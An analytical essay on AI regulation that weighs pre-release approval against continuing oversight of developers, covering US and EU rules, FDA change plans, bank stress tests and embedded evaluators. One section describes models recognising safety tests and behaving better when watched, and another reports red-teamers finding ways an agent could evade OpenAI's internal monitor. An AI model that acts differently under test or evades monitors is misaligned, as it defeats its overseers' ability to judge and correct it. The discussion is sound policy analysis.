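Requiring official approval before release would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model behind most of it was an internal prototype. But no incident plan can recall a model that anyone has been free to download. Governments therefore have to decide how much effort to put into approving models and how much into monitoring their developers.

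### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it after release. If a flaw does $1 million of harm a day and the developer fixes it in ten days, the harm totals $10 million. If the same flaw is in an open-weight model and people keep using the original copies for three years, the harm totals about $1.1 billion. A test that would have caught the flaw before release is worth over 100 times as much in the second case.

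A model can cause permanent harm even if it never leaves the developer's computers. If someone learns from a model how to make a dangerous virus, closing that person's account the next day achieves very little.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out how approval might develop. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, and later submit a structured argument that a run was safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. Eventually regulators might have to approve the run itself, as they approve rocket launches. They would also control a "release gate", where they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield expected this to burden only a few companies, once or twice a year. Developers now release new versions more often than that, so regulators would have more reviews to do than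 Belfield expected if every version had to pass the gate.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants governments to define which AI systems are too dangerous to build, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls testing before release necessary but not sufficient, because thieves can steal a model that its developer has decided not to release, and someone can alter a model after it has passed its tests. CFG cites research in which removing a model's safeguards cost as little as $200.

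CFG is right that approving a model at release comes too late to prevent its theft. But a regulator has even less evidence before training than at release, a severe form of the Collingridge dilemma. A ban on a clearly defined kind of system could work before training, but it is much harder to guarantee what a new model will be unable to do, because developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it.

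### A certificate for a product that keeps changing

Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for continuing oversight in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, on the grounds that nobody can test a general-purpose model for every task, tool and setting it will meet. A regulator can't test how a model will use a tool that doesn't exist yet. Stoica would keep testing before release as a baseline but rely mainly on independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection.

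Stoica's comparison with crime is weaker than the argument about testing. Society does restrict some capabilities in advance, for example by controlling who may own explosives. Punishment afterwards also works less well if the damage is more than the company could pay for, or if the harm comes from one of a million copies of a model running on strangers' computers. Stoica concedes part of this, noting that drivers and doctors need qualifications before they start. Stoica also co-founded Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, and so has a business interest in continuous evaluation.

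The balance between approving models before release and continually testing their developers should depend on what a developer could still do after release. For an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, regulators have to rely mainly on approval. They can allow the release of a hosted model after a lighter check if the developer has shown that it can notice problems and restrict the service quickly, which requires testing the company as well as the model.

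### Where US federal policy stands

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to obtain approval before releasing an AI model. The government has instead asked for early access. On 5 May the administration announced that several developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, examine models before release, according to the consultancy EY. More than 60 of President Trump's allies reportedly urged him to require testing and approval, but he postponed an order on the subject. The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

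The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works like this:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use it to strengthen their defences.
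4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly bars using this section to create a licensing or approval requirement. The classified test covers only cyberattacks, so a model poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not qualify.

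Outsiders can't easily judge the arrangement because the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody placed to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The government would still make the final decision, but with an independent technical opinion.

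After the summer's hacking incidents, the White House turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

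On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed the first deadlines under the accord, which remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). It is easier to check that a company has hired an auditor on time than to check whether the auditor sees anything important.

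Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally, a requirement that would have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders almost at once. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

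Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Companies may well feel they need federal approval, but the June order gives officials no power to require it.

### Assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards in Europe

The EU AI Act combines both methods for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the maker must manage its risks, document its accuracy and show through a "conformity assessment" that it meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the maker carries out this assessment itself, so no outside body approves the system. Some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices, may need an outside body to assess them.

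After the sale, the maker must follow a written plan for collecting data on how the software performs. Employers that use it must watch for problems and report them to the maker. The maker must report serious incidents, and national authorities can order corrections or take the product off the market. If the maker changes the software substantially, for instance by selling it for a new purpose such as helping decide whom to dismiss, it must go through the conformity assessment again. If the software keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker described in the original assessment do not require a new one.

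Stoica thinks the Act still relies too heavily on assessment before sale. Nobody can yet judge this from experience, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

A separate part of the Act covers frontier models, and it does not require approval either. Developers must evaluate their models, reduce the largest risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model or restrict it. This approach suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

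### Approving future changes to medical software

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical devices before the maker has made them. In its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised two years later, the FDA asks makers of AI software to include in their applications a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

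Software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might catch 90% of them, and its maker might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from more hospitals. The maker's protocol would specify which scans it will use for training, which it will keep back for testing, and how it will inform doctors. In it, the maker would also commit to every new version catching at least 90%, both overall and on each common make of scanner.

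- If the retrained version catches 93% of strokes and at least 90% on every make of scanner, the maker can release it without a new application.
- If it catches 93% overall but 84% on one make, it fails the protocol, and the maker keeps the old version in use.
- If the maker wants the software to find tumours too, it needs a new application, because that changes what the product is for.

This is a form of planned adaptation. Without it, a maker that had to file a new application for every improvement might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork.

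The method works because the software has one purpose and doctors agree on how to measure success. A general-purpose model has many uses and no agreed measure of success, and training can change its abilities abruptly. A regulator could still approve routine updates in advance as long as a new version's scores on tests of hacking and biological knowledge stayed below set limits, and reopen the approval if a version exceeded them or gained a powerful new tool. This approach would miss dangers that the tests didn't cover.

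### Comparing an AI developer with a bank

People who want continuing tests of AI developers often look to bank stress tests. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* includes a case study of these tests by Judge. The legal scholar Noam Kolt also draws on financial regulation in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), which proposes principles for preparing for rare, very damaging AI failures. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, give worst cases more weight, keep trying new methods, and combine methods that are unlikely to fail together. The last principle is a good reason to use both approval before release and later testing, provided the two don't rely on the same evidence.

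A bank test has five parts, and some carry over to AI much better than others.

| Part of the test | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A deep recession | A stolen model, an escaped agent or a new way around safeguards |
| Measured quantity | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Nothing agreed |
| Loss model | Estimates based on many past defaults | Few comparable incidents, many of them secret |
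| Pass mark | A minimum ratio set by regulators | Mostly thresholds that developers set for themselves |
| Remedy | Keep profits or raise new capital | Repair, restrict or delay the model |

Scenarios are the easiest part of bank stress testing to apply to AI. A regulator could give every developer the same scenario and compare the results, as the Federal Reserve does with banks. But an AI scenario may be harder to write than a recession scenario, where the effect of unemployment on borrowers is roughly known. Kolt points out that people see only the AI abilities they test for, so the scenario's writer may not know what the model could do in it.

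The main gap in the comparison between banks and AI developers is what a stress test would measure. A bank's capital is in the same unit as its losses and can absorb most kinds of them, but an AI developer has no such all-purpose reserve. Excellent protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from getting help with a weapon. The developer's money could compensate victims of a cyberattack, but it can't reverse a pandemic. In this respect a developer is more like a nuclear plant than a bank. Mehta's "compute at risk" formula, described earlier, gives a single number for an AI model's danger but doesn't measure the capacity to absorb harm.

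Without a common unit, the loss model has nothing definite to estimate. Banks' models struggled in 2020 even though banks had records of many thousands of defaults from several recessions. Estimates of the damage from an AI model that escapes its developer could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, so a pass mark based on them would depend mostly on who made the estimate.

A pass mark can also make a safety test less reliable, because a developer that needs a certain score can train its model to do well on that test. Kolt cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Banks can game their tests too, as the dispute over the Fed's models showed, but a bank that raises capital to pass is better protected against many kinds of loss.

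US regulators could run a rigorous bank test in 2009 because, as Judge explains, Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion that it could use for rescues. If an AI regulator found that a model used by hundreds of hospitals was unsafe, and the hospitals could neither switch to another model nor work without one, the regulator would have a strong reason to play down the finding. Arranging fallbacks beforehand would make honest testing easier.

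Judge also notes that banks run their own stress tests, which supervisors use to learn how well each bank manages risk. AI regulators can adopt this practice without an equivalent of bank capital, because they would be assessing how the company works.

### Timing a developer's response

A test of a developer could measure how quickly it deals with a specified emergency. The closest model in finance is the Bank of England's time limit for restoring payments. For the theft of a model, a developer's safety margin is:

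**margin = time needed to copy the model − time to notice − time to cut the connection**

Testers can avoid putting the real model at risk by placing a dummy file of the same size on the protected system and trying to smuggle that out. If the file is 2 terabytes and testers can send out 50 megabytes a second, copying it takes about 11 hours. If staff notice after four hours and need one more to cut the connection, they stop the transfer about six hours before it would finish, with less than half the file copied.

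The developer could limit outgoing traffic to 5 megabytes a second, which would stretch the copying to 111 hours, but a slow leak is also harder to spot. If nobody notices it for five days, the margin is minus ten hours, and the testers get everything. The regulator should therefore treat this as a reverse stress test and look for the speed at which the developer has the smallest margin.

A good record in a few drills is weaker evidence than it seems. A developer that catches all 20 simulated thefts could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, miss up to about 14% of such thefts. That calculation assumes that the drills resemble real thefts and that one result doesn't affect the next, though staff who have just been through a drill are likely to be more alert.

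For a dangerous service, the regulator could time the response starting when testers report a way to make a model give harmful instructions. It would need to track when the fix reaches every service that offers the model. Suppose the model gives 100 harmful answers an hour, 70 through the developer's own service and 30 through cloud companies that resell it. The developer blocks the method in six hours, after its own service has given 420 harmful answers. The resellers take 48 hours to install the same fix and give 1,440. A test that recorded only the developer's six hours would miss more than three-quarters of the harmful answers. The regulator should also count the legitimate requests that the new filter blocks, because a developer could otherwise record a fast time by disabling much of the service.

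Other useful measures don't need an emergency. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests some in *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a developer under federal supervision. In the story, the developer reports each quarter how much of its research is done by AI systems on their own, and what share of that output people review. Resident examiners make separate estimates, and a large difference between the two would need explaining.

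These measures can't be converted into one another, so a regulator would have to set a limit for each. That is less simple than a capital ratio, but the developer would at least know what to repair. The regulator would also have to revise the limits often, because a response time that is adequate against human thieves may be much too slow against AI agents.

### When a model suspects a test

One obstacle to testing the models themselves is that an AI model, unlike a bank's loan portfolio, might behave better because it is being examined. CFG warned that an advanced model could recognise a safety test and hide what it would otherwise do. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to do something similar, detecting emissions tests and polluting less during them. An AI model might do this without being programmed to, since it may learn in training what tests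 look like.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported a result from one of the institute's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test.

The figure covers one model in one set of tests. A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and the figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. If the model suspected a test nearly as often when working for real customers, its behaviour in the two settings might not differ much.

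If suspicion does improve behaviour, though, tests could greatly understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.2% of cases. If customers' requests never make it suspect a test, it will misbehave in 5% of them, 25 times the rate testers saw. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve this. The institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model might recognise a test without showing this in its text.

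Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. They can also study the model's internal activity or monitor what it does for customers. Monitoring catches misbehaviour only after it has begun, so it is a poor substitute for approval before release if the first mistake could be a catastrophe. For most other dangers, models' awareness of tests strengthens the case for continuing oversight. It also makes drills for the developer's staff more valuable, because the time they need to cut a connection doesn't depend on whether the model has detected the test.

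### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer than a single test. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

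| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Six staff of a non-profit | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Government employees |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | The bank's records, by law |
| Publication | METR publishes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | Assessors publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Examination findings are normally secret |
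| Power to order repairs | None | None | Supervisors can issue binding orders and fines |

The AI evaluators are freer than bank examiners to publish their findings. In November, for example, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It said that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, which a paid consultant might have hesitated to say.

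Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the same assessment that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since competitors would value details of how to accelerate AI research. As a result, however, readers had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. An official body with access to the unredacted report could check both the conclusion and the need for each redaction.

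Close access has also led to fixes. In a separate three-week exercise, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR reported several ways an agent could evade it. When the testing began, the system didn't cover training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training for its most capable models. An outsider who saw only the finished models would have been unlikely to find this gap.

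METR's terms are not typical even at Anthropic, whose other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism without being asked. Bank supervisors are less tempted to do this because banks can't send them away, although examiners can grow too friendly with people they see every day.

In ARI's fictional account, the developer can't refuse its team of ten to 12 federal examiners. A separate group of government specialists tests each new model for up to 30 days before the company uses it internally. When they find that a model is better at hacking than the company believed, the lead examiner sends a letter, and the company has seven days to produce a plan. In the meantime it has to stop using the model, as its own published safety policy requires. Enforcing the company's own promise is a neat way to set a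 pass mark without an equivalent of capital, but it would tempt companies to promise less. ARI deals with this by having the regulator set minimum standards and raise them over time.

Government examiners can come under political pressure. Staff at the federal testing centre, now renamed CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. If the White House wants a favoured company's model to succeed, an examiner who reports to it may find it harder to object than a METR employee would.

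Legal powers also do little good if regulators don't use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness, roughly three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the faults, but their superiors were slow to force the bank to correct them.

Still, a voluntary arrangement can't force a company to correct a problem, even slowly. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can publish a warning, but can't demand a document outside the agreed terms, stop a training run or insist on a retest. The company can decline to renew the agreement after a bad report. Evaluators also can't enter a company that doesn't invite them, and a developer has less reason to invite them the more it has to hide.
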